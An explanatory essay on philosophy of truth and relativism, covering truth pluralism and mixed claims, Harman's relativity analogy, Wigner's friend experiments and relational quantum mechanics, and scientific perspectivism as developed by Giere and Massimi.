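Zhang similarly holds that a mixed compound such as "This cat is wet and funny" is true only in the deflationist's sense and has no truth property of its own.

Pluralists who use the equivalence schema in this way have to explain why it holds for every kind of truth, since they do not treat it as basic. Zhang explains this by matching each kind of truth with a theory of meaning. "This cat is wet" is true if the thing "this cat" stands for has the property "wet" stands for, and on one theory of meaning, that is what it takes for the cat to be wet. "This cat is funny" might be true if people are warranted in asserting it, and on a different theory, that is what it takes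 for the cat to be funny.

This commits strong pluralists to more than one account of how words relate to the world. "Wet" applies to a cat because of the state of its fur, but "funny" applies because people are warranted in calling the cat funny. The account of "funny" also removes the gap between being funny and our being warranted in saying so, and Wright thinks any kind of truth has to leave that gap open. Replacing warrant with superassertibility would reopen it a little.

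Zhang's solution also weakens an argument for pluralism, that truth explains why people succeed in what they do. Suppose Charles believes that his hammer is in the basement or the bedroom, looks in both places and finds it. If the disjunction has no truth property, its truth can't explain why he succeeded. Zhang answers that the truth of one half of the belief, such as that the hammer is in the bedroom, explains his success. This works for compounds whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts, but not for "the audience left because the jokes were not funny", which could be false even if the audience left and the jokes were not funny.

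### Is "cruelty causes lasting harm" moral or empirical?

All these replies assume that each simple claim is true in some particular way. Pluralists usually say that the way depends on the claim's domain, but it is hard to say which domain "Cruelty causes lasting harm" belongs to. It looks empirical, because psychologists could investigate it by following bullied children into adulthood. But they would need moral judgment to decide which children had suffered cruelty and perhaps which later differences counted as harm. The philosopher Gila Sher raised the same problem with "Causing pain is bad", which combines physical, mental and moral concepts.

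Lynch suggested rephrasing such claims so that they fall into one domain, for example as "We ought not cause pain", but it is doubtful that the new wording means the same thing. Another suggestion is that a claim's predicate determines its domain, so "Speeding is illegal" is a legal claim and "The Mona Lisa is beautiful" is an aesthetic one. By this rule, "Causing lasting harm is cruel" is a moral claim. "Cruelty causes lasting harm" is an empirical claim unless "harm" is a moral word, and whether it is one was part of the original question.

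Jeremy Wyatt thinks some claims belong to several domains. But then a claim might be true in one way and false in another. For example, the belief that cruelty causes lasting harm could fit into a coherent moral outlook even if studies found no lasting effects. Sher avoids domains by letting each concept in a claim contribute to how the whole claim corresponds to reality. Stewart-Wallace, in *An Old Solution to the Problem of Mixed Atomics*, argues that both solutions fail, and that pluralists should replace correspondence and coherence with Wright's criteria for how objective a practice is.

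Lynch's view of domains contains a tension. He holds that every simple claim belongs to exactly one domain but, as Cotnoir points out, he also admits that the types of concept that define domains shade into one another.

*Truth pluralism without domains* (Gamester 2022) argues that pluralists don't need domains. They need only a rule for which claims are true in which way, and their existing reasons for pluralism supply one. Lynch thinks correspondence requires causal links between our concepts and things in the world. This suggests the rule that a belief is true by correspondence only if none of its concepts stands for something abstract, non-natural or dependent on minds. Edwards distinguishes objective properties from projected ones. Things count as furry because they are furry, whereas a motorbike may be cool only because people count it as cool. This suggests the rule that true claims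 are true by correspondence if they attribute objective properties, but not if they attribute projected ones.

The two rules can give different results for "Cruelty causes lasting harm." If cruelty is a non-natural property, the claim is not true by correspondence under the rule based on Lynch's view. Under the rule based on Edwards's view, only the property attributed to cruelty matters, which here is causing lasting harm. If an act can cause harm whatever anyone thinks of it, that property is objective and the claim is true by correspondence. Gamester's rules remove the need to draw borders between subjects, but pluralists would still have to settle what cruelty and harm are before they could say how claims about them are true.

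### Simpler explanations

Deflationists have the shortest account of the cat argument. If this cat is wet and this cat is funny, then it is wet and funny, and the equivalence schema lets us add "true" wherever it is convenient. Being wet is very different from being funny, but the difference is between two features of cats, not between two kinds of truth. Zhang's solution makes this position more tempting. If "true" need not name a property in compounds, generalisations and the definition of validity, it is fair to ask why it should name one when we apply it to "this cat is wet".

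Deflationism is weakest at explaining generalisation, which deflationists take to be the purpose of the word "true". Someone might accept every sentence of the form "if Ana said that *p*, then *p*" without realising that these are all the sentences of that form, and so might not accept that everything Ana said is true. Philosophers disagree about whether deflationists can explain the step from the individual sentences to the generalisation without saying more about truth. Pluralists can also appeal to Wright's argument that truth is a standard for beliefs and that the schema does not explain what it is to meet that standard.

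Someone who accepts Wright's argument can still be a monist. Suppose a cat's funniness is its tendency to amuse people. Then both premises correspond to facts about the cat, though only one of these facts depends on people. Valid arguments preserve correspondence, and a conjunction is true when each part corresponds to a fact. Monists also don't need to decide whether "Cruelty causes lasting harm" is moral or empirical, because it is true in the same way whatever its subject. They still have to explain what facts claims about numbers and morals correspond to, which is the question that led to the scope problem. In *Shopping for truth pluralism*, Gamester (2021) nevertheless describes the motivations for pluralism as underdeveloped.

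Pragmatists offer a single account of truth that does not start from correspondence. Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, makes three objections to the pluralism of Wright and Lynch:

- It is cumbersome, and perhaps spurious, to introduce several concepts of truth because people inquire into different subjects in different ways.
- Several truth properties require an elaborate metaphysics, with mathematical, causal and ethical properties as well as concrete ones.
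- If truth about cats is correspondence and truth about comedy is something less, a critic can say that only correspondence is real truth.

The objection about concepts does not apply to pluralists who accept a single concept of truth, as Wright and Lynch do. The objection about metaphysics is only partly fair, since pluralists often choose coherence or superassertibility for ethics to avoid positing independent moral facts. The third objection is the hardest to answer, because it gives a reason not to count all the kinds as truth.

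Misak's alternative comes from Peirce and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In the 1920s Ramsey criticised Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which allowed only claims that picture states of affairs to be true. That excluded ethics, and even general claims such as "arsenic is poisonous". Ramsey answered that we need general claims, both in science and in the rest of life. He also criticised Wittgenstein for treating ethics as important when, on Wittgenstein's own theory, nobody could say anything meaningful about it. Ramsey objected, "What we can't do, we can't do, and it's no good trying." For Ramsey, a belief is a habit that guides action. Believing that all humans are mortal partly means being ready to treat anyone we meet as mortal. Misak holds that a true belief, whatever its subject, is one that would always serve us well and that no further inquiry would overturn.

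This removes the puzzle about conjunctions. Misak relies on the philosopher David Wiggins's list of the marks of truth, which includes the principle that the conjunction of any true beliefs is true. Misak also allows a disjunction to be true when none of its parts is true. There may be no truth about which charity Misak should give $1,000 to out of Oxfam, a local food bank and Doctors Without Borders, but it can be true that it would be right to give it to one of the three.

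The cat that got wet unseen is a problem for Misak because no inquiry would overturn the belief that it stayed dry. Wiggins claims in his list only that people will agree on a truth "under favourable circumstances", so Misak can answer that anyone who had been watching would have seen a wet cat. But the watcher would have seen a wet cat because the cat was wet, and correspondence theorists start from that fact.

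The unseen cat is also the pluralist's best evidence that there are different kinds of truth, since nothing seems to be funny without anyone being able to find out. The same test gives a mixed result for "Cruelty causes lasting harm". A victim might suffer for years and die without anyone being able to detect the harm, but it is much harder to imagine cruel treatment that nobody, however well informed, could recognise as cruel. So the test separates harm from cruelty more easily than it shows what kind of truth the whole claim has. Pluralists can still say that simple claims about wet fur and about comedy are true in different ways, while monists can say that wetness and funniness are different things. We can reason about a wet and funny cat without settling which of them is right.

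## Does physics show that facts depend on the observer?

Relativism is most plausible about taste, but people often cite physics in its favour too. According to special relativity, whether two events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a measurement can have a result for one observer and not for another.

### Light on a fast train

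A frame of reference is a system for assigning positions and times to events, usually one attached to an object such as a train or a platform. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity starts from the principle that light has the same speed in every frame that moves at constant velocity.

Suppose a train 600 metres long passes a platform at 60% of the speed of light. As the middle of the train passes a woman on the platform, a lamp at that point sends light towards both ends of the train. Light travels 300 metres in about one microsecond (a millionth of a second).

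In the train's frame, the light travels 300 metres each way, so it reaches both ends after 1 microsecond. In the platform's frame, the train is moving, and moving objects are shorter along their direction of motion, by a fifth at this speed. Each end is therefore 240 metres from the lamp when the light sets out. The back of the train moves towards the light and meets it after 0.5 microseconds. The front moves away from the light, which takes 2 microseconds to catch up.

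| | Train's frame | Platform's frame |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaches the back after | 1 microsecond | 0.5 microseconds |
| Light reaches the front after | 1 microsecond | 2 microseconds |
| Time between the two arrivals | 0 | 1.5 microseconds |
| Distance between the two arrivals | 600 metres | 750 metres |
| Spacetime interval | 600 metres | 600 metres |

To calculate the interval, we convert the time between the arrivals into the distance light covers in that time, which is 450 metres in the platform's frame. Then 750² − 450² = 360,000 = 600², so the interval is 600 metres. The interval between two events is the same in every frame, and so are the laws of physics.

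The arrivals are simultaneous in the train's frame and not in the platform's, and neither frame is the correct one. But "the arrivals are simultaneous relative to the train" is true for both the passengers and the woman on the platform, who can work it out from her own measurements. A frame is not a psychological point of view, since it need not have anybody in it and a passenger can calculate in the platform's frame. The order of two events differs between frames only if the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them, so the lamp shines before the light arrives in every frame.

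### Harman's model for morality

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman models moral relativism on the relativity of simultaneity. He holds that an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, just as two distant events are simultaneous only in relation to a frame of reference. He defines a moral framework as a set of demands that a person has strong reasons to follow.

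Suppose Jack's framework forbids eating meat and Jill's allows it. Jack says eating meat is wrong, Jill says it is not, and Harman counts both remarks as true. By the equivalence schema, eating meat then seems to be both wrong and not wrong. Harman replies that the schema does not apply to relative claims. If Jill looks down from Saturn and says that Harman is moving, he can agree that her remark is true without concluding that he is moving, because he is sitting still relative to his own surroundings.

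The analogy shows that a notion everyone took to be absolute can turn out to involve a relation and still remain in use. So moral relativism is not absurd merely because moral judgments seem absolute. The analogy does not show that morality is like this. Physicists accept the relativity of simultaneity because of what it explains about light and motion, and a moral relativist needs separate evidence. The analogy also does not support the idea that one proposition can be true for Jack and false for Jill, because once we name the frameworks, we have two propositions, both true for everybody.

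In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian argues that the analogy also fails at a deeper level. Physicists relativise simultaneity to a frame of reference, which is not a conception of anything, whereas Harman relativises wrongness to a set of views about right and wrong. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Calling something "phlogiston according to the old theory" describes the theory, not a kind of phlogiston. Boghossian's objection about slavery, that "wrong according to code M" only describes M, rests on the same point.

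On Harman's definition, a framework applies to Jack only if he has strong reasons to follow it. So "wrong relative to Jack's framework" implies not only that a code contains a certain rule but also that Jack has strong reasons to follow that code. If it is simply true that he has those reasons, there is at least one absolute truth about what people have reason to do, which is close to what moral relativists wanted to avoid.

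### Wigner's friend

Quantum mechanics is a harder case, because the results of measurements may themselves be relative. An electron's spin, measured along any direction, always comes out either up or down. Physicists can prepare an electron in a superposition of the two that gives each result a probability of one half. The two possibilities can also interfere, which affects the results of other measurements. Textbooks give two rules for how such states change. The state of an isolated system changes smoothly and predictably, but when somebody measures the system, its state jumps, or "collapses", to one that fits the result. The rules do not specify what counts as a measurement.

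In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner described a situation in which the two rules conflict:

1. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures an electron in a superposition and sees, for example, "up".
2. By the collapse rule, the friend now describes the electron as up.
3. Wigner, outside, regards the whole laboratory as an isolated system and applies the smooth rule. He describes it as a superposition of "electron up, friend saw up" and "electron down, friend saw down".
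4. Wigner could in principle test this by measuring the entire laboratory. If he is right, a suitable measurement gives the same result every time. If the state had collapsed, it would do so only half the time.

The friend could even pass out a note reading "I saw a definite result", without revealing which, and Wigner's description would still hold.

Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, points out that if Wigner asks the friend for the result in some runs, the two agree on what it was. They disagree about whether and when the state collapsed, but the result could still be an absolute fact that was hidden from Wigner, rather than one that exists only for the friend.

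### A theorem about four observers

To rule out such hidden facts, physicists had to add more observers. Časlav Brukner proposed a scenario in which Charlie and Debbie sit in separate sealed laboratories, and each measures one of a pair of entangled particles, whose results are correlated. Alice is outside and can either ask Charlie for his result or measure his whole laboratory, which erases his record and memory of the result. Bob has the same choice with Debbie.

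We can write each result as +1 or −1, using *c* and *d* for what Charlie and Debbie see and *a* and *b* for Alice's and Bob's own measurements. The sum *ab* + *ad* + *cb* − *cd* equals *a*(*b* + *d*) + *c*(*b* − *d*). One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2 in every run. Its average therefore cannot exceed 2, but for suitable particles and measurements, quantum mechanics predicts an average of about 2.83.

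Nobody can collect all four results in one run, because Alice's measurement erases *c* and Bob's erases *d*. The four products have to come from different runs, and Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, identify three assumptions that allow us to combine them:

- *Absoluteness of observed events.* If Charlie saw +1, that is a single real event and not relative to anyone. So *c* has a value even in runs where Alice erases the record.
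- *No-superdeterminism.* What Charlie and Debbie see is independent of the choices that Alice and Bob freely make afterwards.
- *Locality.* Alice's choice does not affect the probabilities of Bob's distant results, or the reverse.

On these assumptions, the average of *cb* is the same whether or not Alice asks Charlie, so we can measure it in the runs where she asks him. The same reasoning applies to the other products, so the limit of 2 holds. If quantum mechanics correctly predicts what happens to laboratories with observers inside, at least one of the assumptions is false.

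In his earlier argument, Brukner assumed that measurements have definite results whether or not anyone performs them. Many physicists already rejected that assumption, so they could accept his conclusion without giving up any fact that someone had observed. Bong and colleagues assume only that results people actually obtain are absolute. Their assumptions are also weaker than those of Bell's theorem, the 1964 result that rules out local explanations of quantum correlations. With three choices each for Alice and Bob, they derived a new limit of 6 for a longer sum. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) reports that quantum mechanics allows about 7.345.

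### Photons in place of friends

Proietti, Pickston and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental test of local observer-independence*, tested Brukner's inequality with six photons. Two entangled photons served as the particles, and each "friend" was another pair of photons. One photon in each of these pairs signalled that a measurement had taken place, and the other stored the result in its polarisation, the direction in which light vibrates. Over 360 hours, the researchers detected all six photons together 1,794 times. The sum in the inequality was 2.416 ± 0.075, more than five standard deviations above the limit of 2.

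Bong and colleagues used a photon's path as the friend. The photon's polarisation determined which of two paths it took, so the path recorded the polarisation. Alice could put in a mirror to reveal the path, which was equivalent to asking the friend for the result, or undo the measurement by bringing the two paths back together. With strongly entangled photons, the results broke the new limit. With slightly weaker entanglement, the results broke Bell's limits but none of the limits that follow from the three assumptions.

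Whether these experiments bear on observers at all depends on what counts as an observer. Proietti and colleagues include any physical system that extracts information from another and stores it. They argue that a stricter definition would require new physics, since quantum theory does not distinguish between small systems and large ones. But *Are Events Absolute?* (2025) calls it highly contestable that an interaction with a photon resembles a measurement. Someone can believe that people's observations are absolute without believing that a photon's path is. Bong and colleagues describe their own experiment as a proof of principle.

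In practice, the friend cannot be a human. Alice would have to keep the laboratory perfectly isolated, because the method fails if any trace of the result escapes, and then reverse everything that had happened in it, including changes in Charlie's brain. Some physicists have proposed using an artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer instead, since Alice could reverse its steps. Del Santo and Gisin regard this as science fiction for the foreseeable future and consider it debatable whether such a program would be an observer.

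### Which interpretations keep absolute facts?

Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on which assumption to give up, or on whether Alice could succeed at all.

| Interpretation | What happens when the friend measures | Is the result a fact for everyone? | What its supporters give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles always have positions, which settle the result | Yes | Locality |
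| Objective collapse | Superpositions physically break down before they reach the size of an observer | Yes | Standard quantum mechanics for large objects |
| Many worlds | Both results occur, in different branches of the universe | Only within a branch | A single result for each measurement |
| Relational quantum mechanics | A result occurs relative to the friend | No | Results that are not relative to any system |
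| QBism | The friend has an experience and updates personal expectations | No | Quantum states as descriptions of the world |

Supporters of many worlds reject absolute results but not absolute facts, because they believe in one universal quantum state that is the same for everybody. Other physicists would give up the no-superdeterminism assumption, but Bong and colleagues knew of no theory that did so and reproduced all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Objective collapse theories predict that the limits would hold for real observers. The photon experiments did not test this, so all three assumptions could still be true.

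### Rovelli's relational interpretation

The physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed relational quantum mechanics in 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* explains that a physical variable has a value only when one system interacts with another, and only relative to that other system. The spin is up relative to the friend but has no value relative to Wigner, who has not yet interacted with the laboratory, so the superposition he assigns is also correct. Rovelli compares this to velocity, which an object has only in relation to another object.

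If Wigner measures the spin and then reads the friend's notebook, the two will match, because the state he assigns allows only "up" with a note of "up" and "down" with a note of "down". But this match is itself relative to Wigner. The orthodox version of the theory postulates that comparing descriptions relative to two systems is meaningless except relative to a third, as *Why does the wavefunction 'collapse' in relational approaches to quantum mechanics?* (2026) puts it. Nothing then guarantees that the note Wigner reads matches what the friend saw. The philosopher Richard Healey objected that this undermines scientific objectivity and the evidence for quantum theory itself. In 2023 Emily Adlam and Rovelli added a postulate connecting the perspectives of different systems, which Healey thinks meets the objection.

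We can also ask whether it is an absolute fact that the spin is up relative to the friend. Bas van Fraassen observed that, in Rovelli's theory, the state a system has relative to an observer is not itself relative to anything. If so, the theory resembles special relativity, and its relational facts are true for everyone. If they are instead relative to a third system, the facts about that system must be relative to a fourth, and so on. *QBism and relational interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2025) treats this regress as a defect. Protagoras faces the same choice when we ask whether it is simply true that the wind is cold for him.

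Recent work has made absolute results harder to defend but has not settled the matter. Walleghem describes an argument with three friends, Alice, Bob and Charlie, and three outside observers, who each measure one friend's laboratory. Suppose all three outside observers get 0. From quantum theory, the first can infer that Bob's and Charlie's results differed, the second that Alice's and Charlie's did, and the third that Alice's and Bob's did. But each friend's result was either 0 or 1, so all three cannot differ. Similar contradictions arise in every run. One can avoid these contradictions by giving up absolute results, but also by denying that quantum theory applies to observers or that its predictions hold for records that nobody can now check.

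*The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2026) argues that Rovelli's definition of an observer as "any physical system" is too minimal, because it leaves unclear how a purely physical system can observe anything. *Relative Information, Relative Facts* (2025), which defends Rovelli's view, concedes that we have to abandon questions about what "really" happens beyond the information available to any physical system.

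### Systems, beliefs and cultures

Even if Rovelli is right, his theory does not describe the kind of relativity that cultural relativists defend. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) quotes him and Andrea Di Biagio as writing that their interpretation "is not about agents, beliefs, observers, or experiences". The electron's spin could be up relative to a stone. Its value relative to the friend's body is the same even if the friend misreads the dial or belongs to a culture that rejects quantum mechanics. QBism comes closer to making facts relative to belief, since its supporters take quantum states to express an agent's expectations, but they do not think that agents can choose which result they get. Covoni (2025), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and (Soft) Perspectivism*, contrasts QBism's strong perspectivism with a "soft" kind in Rovelli's theory, in which the observer only selects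 the experimental context.

Relative facts also become practically indistinguishable from absolute ones at the scale of ordinary life. Air molecules and light constantly interact with a notebook or a thermometer and carry traces of its state into the surroundings. This process, called decoherence, suppresses interference between the possible readings. Rovelli and Di Biagio call the resulting facts stable, because it no longer matters which system we state them relative to. Relational quantum mechanics therefore predicts that two people who read the same thermometer will agree, whatever their cultures.

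## Is scientific knowledge always knowledge from a perspective?

Scientific perspectivists hold that scientists always work from a limited standpoint, which depends on the instruments, concepts and methods of their time and field. For example, two people who read the same thermometer will agree on the number, but they rely on a good deal of physics when they take it to be a temperature. Ronald Giere, an American philosopher of science, gave the view its current form in his 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism*. Perspectivists disagree about whether the standpoint limits only what scientists can know or also affects what is true.

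### What both sides accept

Observation often depends on theory, a dependence philosophers call theory-ladenness. In 1897 the physicist J. J. Thomson sent cathode rays, the beams that make a nearly empty glass tube glow, through a magnetic field and worked out the mass-to-charge ratio of their particles. According to Michela Massimi's *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes* (2012), he inferred the field's strength from the current in a coil, and used the position of the glow on the glass to infer the angle at which the rays bent. Someone who knew nothing of electromagnetic theory would have seen only a patch of light.

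Scientists also have some choice between theories that fit the same evidence, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by data. The phases of Venus, for example, fitted both Copernicus's system and Tycho Brahe's. A failed prediction need not refute a theory either, because every prediction also relies on other assumptions, which may be wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's odd orbit and looked for a planet called Vulcan, but there was none, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

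Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientific standards change as well as theories. Scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of theories, methods, values and exemplary solutions from which they learn which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. As results that do not fit the paradigm, called anomalies, accumulate, the community loses confidence in it and eventually adopts another. People on opposite sides of such a revolution often talk past each other because they disagree about which problems matter and which data are relevant. Other philosophers have argued from the history of science that many once-successful theories turned out to be false, so ours may well be false too. This argument is known as the pessimistic induction.

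Opponents of relativism can accept nearly all of this. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true of a world that does not depend on us. As Massimi points out, they agree that scientists always observe from some vantage point and deny only that it affects the facts. Thomson needed a theory to interpret the glowing patch, but the theory did not determine where the patch would appear. If the evidence fits two theories that contradict each other, it follows only that at least one is false and we can't yet tell which. The pessimistic induction even counts against relativism, because it assumes that the old theories were false. Someone who thinks the sun really did circle the earth for the ancient astronomer Ptolemy can't count his system among the failures.

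Kuhn is harder to place because of his remark about scientists who "live in different worlds". But if a paradigm made its own claims true, it is hard to see how anomalies could arise. Massimi argues that Kuhn did not think paradigms shape the facts.

### Giere's comparison with colour vision

Giere sought a position between relativism and what he called objectivist realism, the view that science can describe nature as God would see it. He modelled it on colour vision. The colour we see depends on the surface, the light and our eyes, and animals with different eyes see the same surface differently. Yet colours are not entirely subjective. Ruyant explains in *Perspectival realism and norms of scientific representation* that Giere started from the fact that we attribute colours to objects and don't say that objects lose their colours in the dark.

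Giere argued that scientific instruments resemble eyes in this respect. A CAT scanner combines a series of X-ray photographs into an image of the brain's structure. A PET scanner detects gamma rays, which technicians use to chart how active different parts of the brain are. Each machine responds to one kind of input and produces one kind of image, and doctors choose between them depending on what they want to know. On Giere's view, nobody has an image of the brain in itself, only images produced by particular methods.

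He then extended the comparison to theories, which he regarded as families of models. A physicist who models a weight bouncing on a spring treats the weight as a single point and ignores disturbances such as air resistance. The model resembles the real spring in some respects and not in others, and the physicist's purposes determine which respects matter. Giere therefore preferred to say that models are similar to their targets, not true of them. He thought scientists could say that, according to a well-confirmed theory, the world seems to be roughly a certain way, but could not drop the qualification "according to a well-confirmed theory". In his words, "truth claims are always relative to a perspective".

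The brain scans do not support so strong a conclusion. If a CAT scan shows a damaged area and a PET scan shows that the area is inactive, both findings are about one brain, and both can be true for everybody. Similarity doesn't make truth relative either. Once the physicist has said in which respects and how closely the model resembles the spring, that claim is simply true or false.

Giere held that there is still a fact of the matter on his view, and illustrated this with an experiment in painting. The architect Filippo Brunelleschi painted the Baptistery in Florence and made a hole in the painting, so that a viewer could use a mirror to compare the picture with the building from the spot where Brunelleschi had stood. People can only see the Baptistery from some particular spot, but it is there whichever spot they choose. Massimi replies that if perspectivism amounts only to this, realists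 can agree with it and it has no philosophical significance.

Other critics have made similar complaints. Anjan Chakravartty thinks perspectivists must mean either that we can't know any non-perspectival facts or that there are none. He thinks the limits of instruments support neither claim. A detector that responds only to electric charge can still reveal that charged bodies exert forces on each other, which is not a fact about detectors. In *Putting Realism in Perspectivism*, Votsis examines four versions of perspectivism. He judges one blatantly false and another true but no threat to realism. The other two would threaten realism if true, but he finds the arguments for them far from compelling.

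### Four kinds of perspectival truth

Massimi is a perspectivist too, but wants to keep the realist's idea that science ought to get things right. In *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018), Massimi asks what in a scientific claim might depend on a perspective. She rejects three answers:

- *What the claim states.* "It is sunny here" states something different in each place, and perhaps "the earth orbits the sun" does so in each period. This is contextualism applied to science. The trouble is that different facts then make the modern claim and the Ptolemaic one true, so it is unclear how either astronomer could correct the other.
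- *Whether the claim is true.* On this answer, which is relativism about truth, a single proposition, that the earth orbits the sun, is true in the modern perspective and false in the Ptolemaic one. Massimi objects that this yields conflicting truths and explains away the disagreement between the astronomers.
- *The rules for working out whether it is true.* "Water is a liquid with viscosity" comes out true by the rules of hydrodynamics, the study of moving fluids, and false by those of statistical mechanics, which treats water as a vast number of molecules. This gets some things right. But if scientists in each perspective apply only their own rules, nothing prevents them from certifying whatever they like, and truth "recedes into the distance".

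Massimi's own answer, set out in *Perspectivism* (Massimi 2017), keeps perspective-dependent rules for assessing claims but adds that scientists in other perspectives must be able to assess the claims too. States of affairs in the world make claims true, and no perspective creates them. To find out whether a claim is true, scientists judge it by standards such as accuracy, testability and fruitfulness, and what it takes to meet these standards differs between periods and fields. A measurement precise enough for Newton would not satisfy a particle physicist today. Scientists with other methods, or in later centuries, then check whether the claim still performs well.

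Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, shows how scientists can check two perspectives against each other. In hydrodynamics it is a basic property that physicists measure and put into their equations. No single molecule is viscous. But where neighbouring layers of water move at different speeds, forces between their molecules transfer momentum, slowing the faster layer and speeding up the slower one. Physicists can derive the liquid's viscosity from this transfer. So the claim that water is viscous, which seemed true in hydrodynamics and false at the molecular level, describes the same water in both perspectives.

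An error in Massimi's text happens to test the theory. The text gives the viscosity of water as 1.983 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, which is about right for warm air, but water at room temperature is roughly fifty times more viscous. The figure is wrong in both hydrodynamics and statistical mechanics, and it would still be wrong if a community of physicists had agreed to accept it.

Massimi treats abandoned theories the same way. Greek astronomers explained planetary motion by transparent crystalline spheres that carried the planets round. The account's own standards included agreement with observation and stable circular orbits, and it failed by those standards once Kepler showed that the orbits are ellipses and Newton explained what keeps planets in them. Massimi allows that the spheres were useful as a first guess at a mechanism, but she says the account was never true, even perspectivally, because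 there are no such spheres. She takes the terms "context of use" and "context of assessment" from MacFarlane, but on her theory a new assessor cannot change a claim's truth value and can only discover that the claim was false all along.

Massimi's account probably leaves nothing for the phrase "perspectival truth" to describe. Massimi says that a claim must meet the standards of one's perspective to be established as true, though meeting them is not sufficient. That is plausible, but a claim can be true before anyone establishes it. A tossed coin, for example, has landed heads or tails even if nobody has looked at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* similarly takes Massimi to separate how we recognise a claim as true, which depends on our perspective, from whether it is true, which does not.

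Massimi herself had already made this distinction in her 2012 paper. Realists may say that we can believe in electric charge because reliable instruments detect it, and that the instruments must be reliable because the existence of charge best explains their success. Massimi objects that this reasoning is circular, because it relies on the instruments to establish their own reliability. Drawing on the philosopher Ernest Sosa, she argues that facts about electrons make our beliefs about them true, but that we justify those beliefs by reflecting on how we came by them, which we always do from a particular perspective.

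### Thirty models of one nucleus

Physicists have about thirty models of the atomic nucleus. In the liquid drop model, it is a drop of incompressible fluid, which helps physicists calculate the energy released when a nucleus splits. In the shell model, protons and neutrons occupy concentric shells, and nuclei with certain "magic numbers" of either particle, such as 2, 8, 20 and 28, are especially stable. In the cluster model, the particles form small groups. A nucleus can hardly be both a continuous fluid and an arrangement of separate particles. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, follows Margaret Morrison in calling this the problem of inconsistent models.

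Morrison thinks perspectivists would be mistaken to say that the nucleus is a drop from one perspective and a set of shells from another. Physicists know that the nucleus obeys quantum mechanics, but the liquid drop model treats it classically, so the model is wrong about what the nucleus is, however good its predictions. The shell model does treat the nucleus as a quantum object, but its predictions sometimes fail. Morrison concludes that perspectivism about these models is just instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction and not as descriptions. She adds that the inconsistency between the models is a scientific problem that no "philosophical wizardry" can solve.

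Chakravartty objects from the opposite side, using the example of salt. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. This doesn't make its solubility depend on a perspective, because salt always has the disposition to dissolve and shows it only under suitable conditions. If rival models describe how one object behaves under different conditions, they too describe facts that hold for everyone, and perspectivism is ordinary realism.

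Defenders of perspectivism have answered in several ways. Alexander Rueger argues that each model describes a property the nucleus has only in relation to certain conditions, so the models do not conflict. This makes the models consistent, but the view is hard to distinguish from Chakravartty's realism. *Models of the Nucleus* goes further toward realism, arguing that the liquid drop and shell models contradict each other if we read them as descriptions of things, but are compatible if we read them as descriptions of processes, such as the splitting of a nucleus or the excitation of one particle inside it.

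Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to comparing scientific knowledge with vision, because the comparison suggests that a model should mirror its object. She prefers to compare it with touch. We feel an object by pressing on it, and what we feel results from a physical interaction that may change the object. Similarly, on her view, scientists make models by handling the world, and the models do not copy it. Critics reply that this does not fit astronomy, since astronomers cannot handle the stars.

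Massimi thinks the contradiction arises only if we expect each model to match part of the nucleus and to state its essential properties. Scientists use many other models to explore what is possible. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, physicists use many models of undetected particles to work out which might exist and which can't. These models can contradict each other harmlessly, just as a detective can consider two suspects for a murder that only one person committed. This account fits the search for new particles well, but it fits the nucleus less well, because physicists already know that nuclei exist and want to know what they are like.

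None of these replies requires the nucleus to be different things for different people. The same physicist may switch between the liquid drop model and the shell model without changing their mind about nuclei.

Rival research communities are a better test, since their members do disagree. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* (Holland, de Regt and Drukarch, 2024) examines such a case. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre as an electrical circuit, and textbooks still explain the nerve signal by the flow of charged atoms through this membrane. But the nerve also gives off heat as the signal passes and then reabsorbs some of it, which the model can't explain. A group of biophysicists therefore treats the signal as a pulse in the membrane, like a sound wave. They reject Hodgkin and Huxley's assumption that the membrane's capacitance,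 its ability to store charge, stays constant during a signal.

Holland and colleagues find that perspectivism does little to show which theory is true. It is more useful for explaining how the rivalry improves understanding, since each group notices questions that the other neglected because of its simplifying assumptions. The two groups judge the same measurements differently, but whether the capacitance changes as a signal travels along a nerve does not depend on either group's perspective.

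### Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* and its critics

Massimi developed the view further in a 2022 book, *Perspectival Realism*. There, a scientific perspective is the actual practice of a scientific community at a particular time, including its instruments and methods as well as its theories. On this view, truth is correspondence with the world, but justification depends on perspective. The book's case studies include models of the nucleus, the climate and dyslexia. A review, *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi* (*Philosophy*, 2023), concludes from the nuclear case that successful science often depends on the work of several communities. The shell model of the nucleus, which won Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen a Nobel Prize, grew out of knowledge these communities shared.

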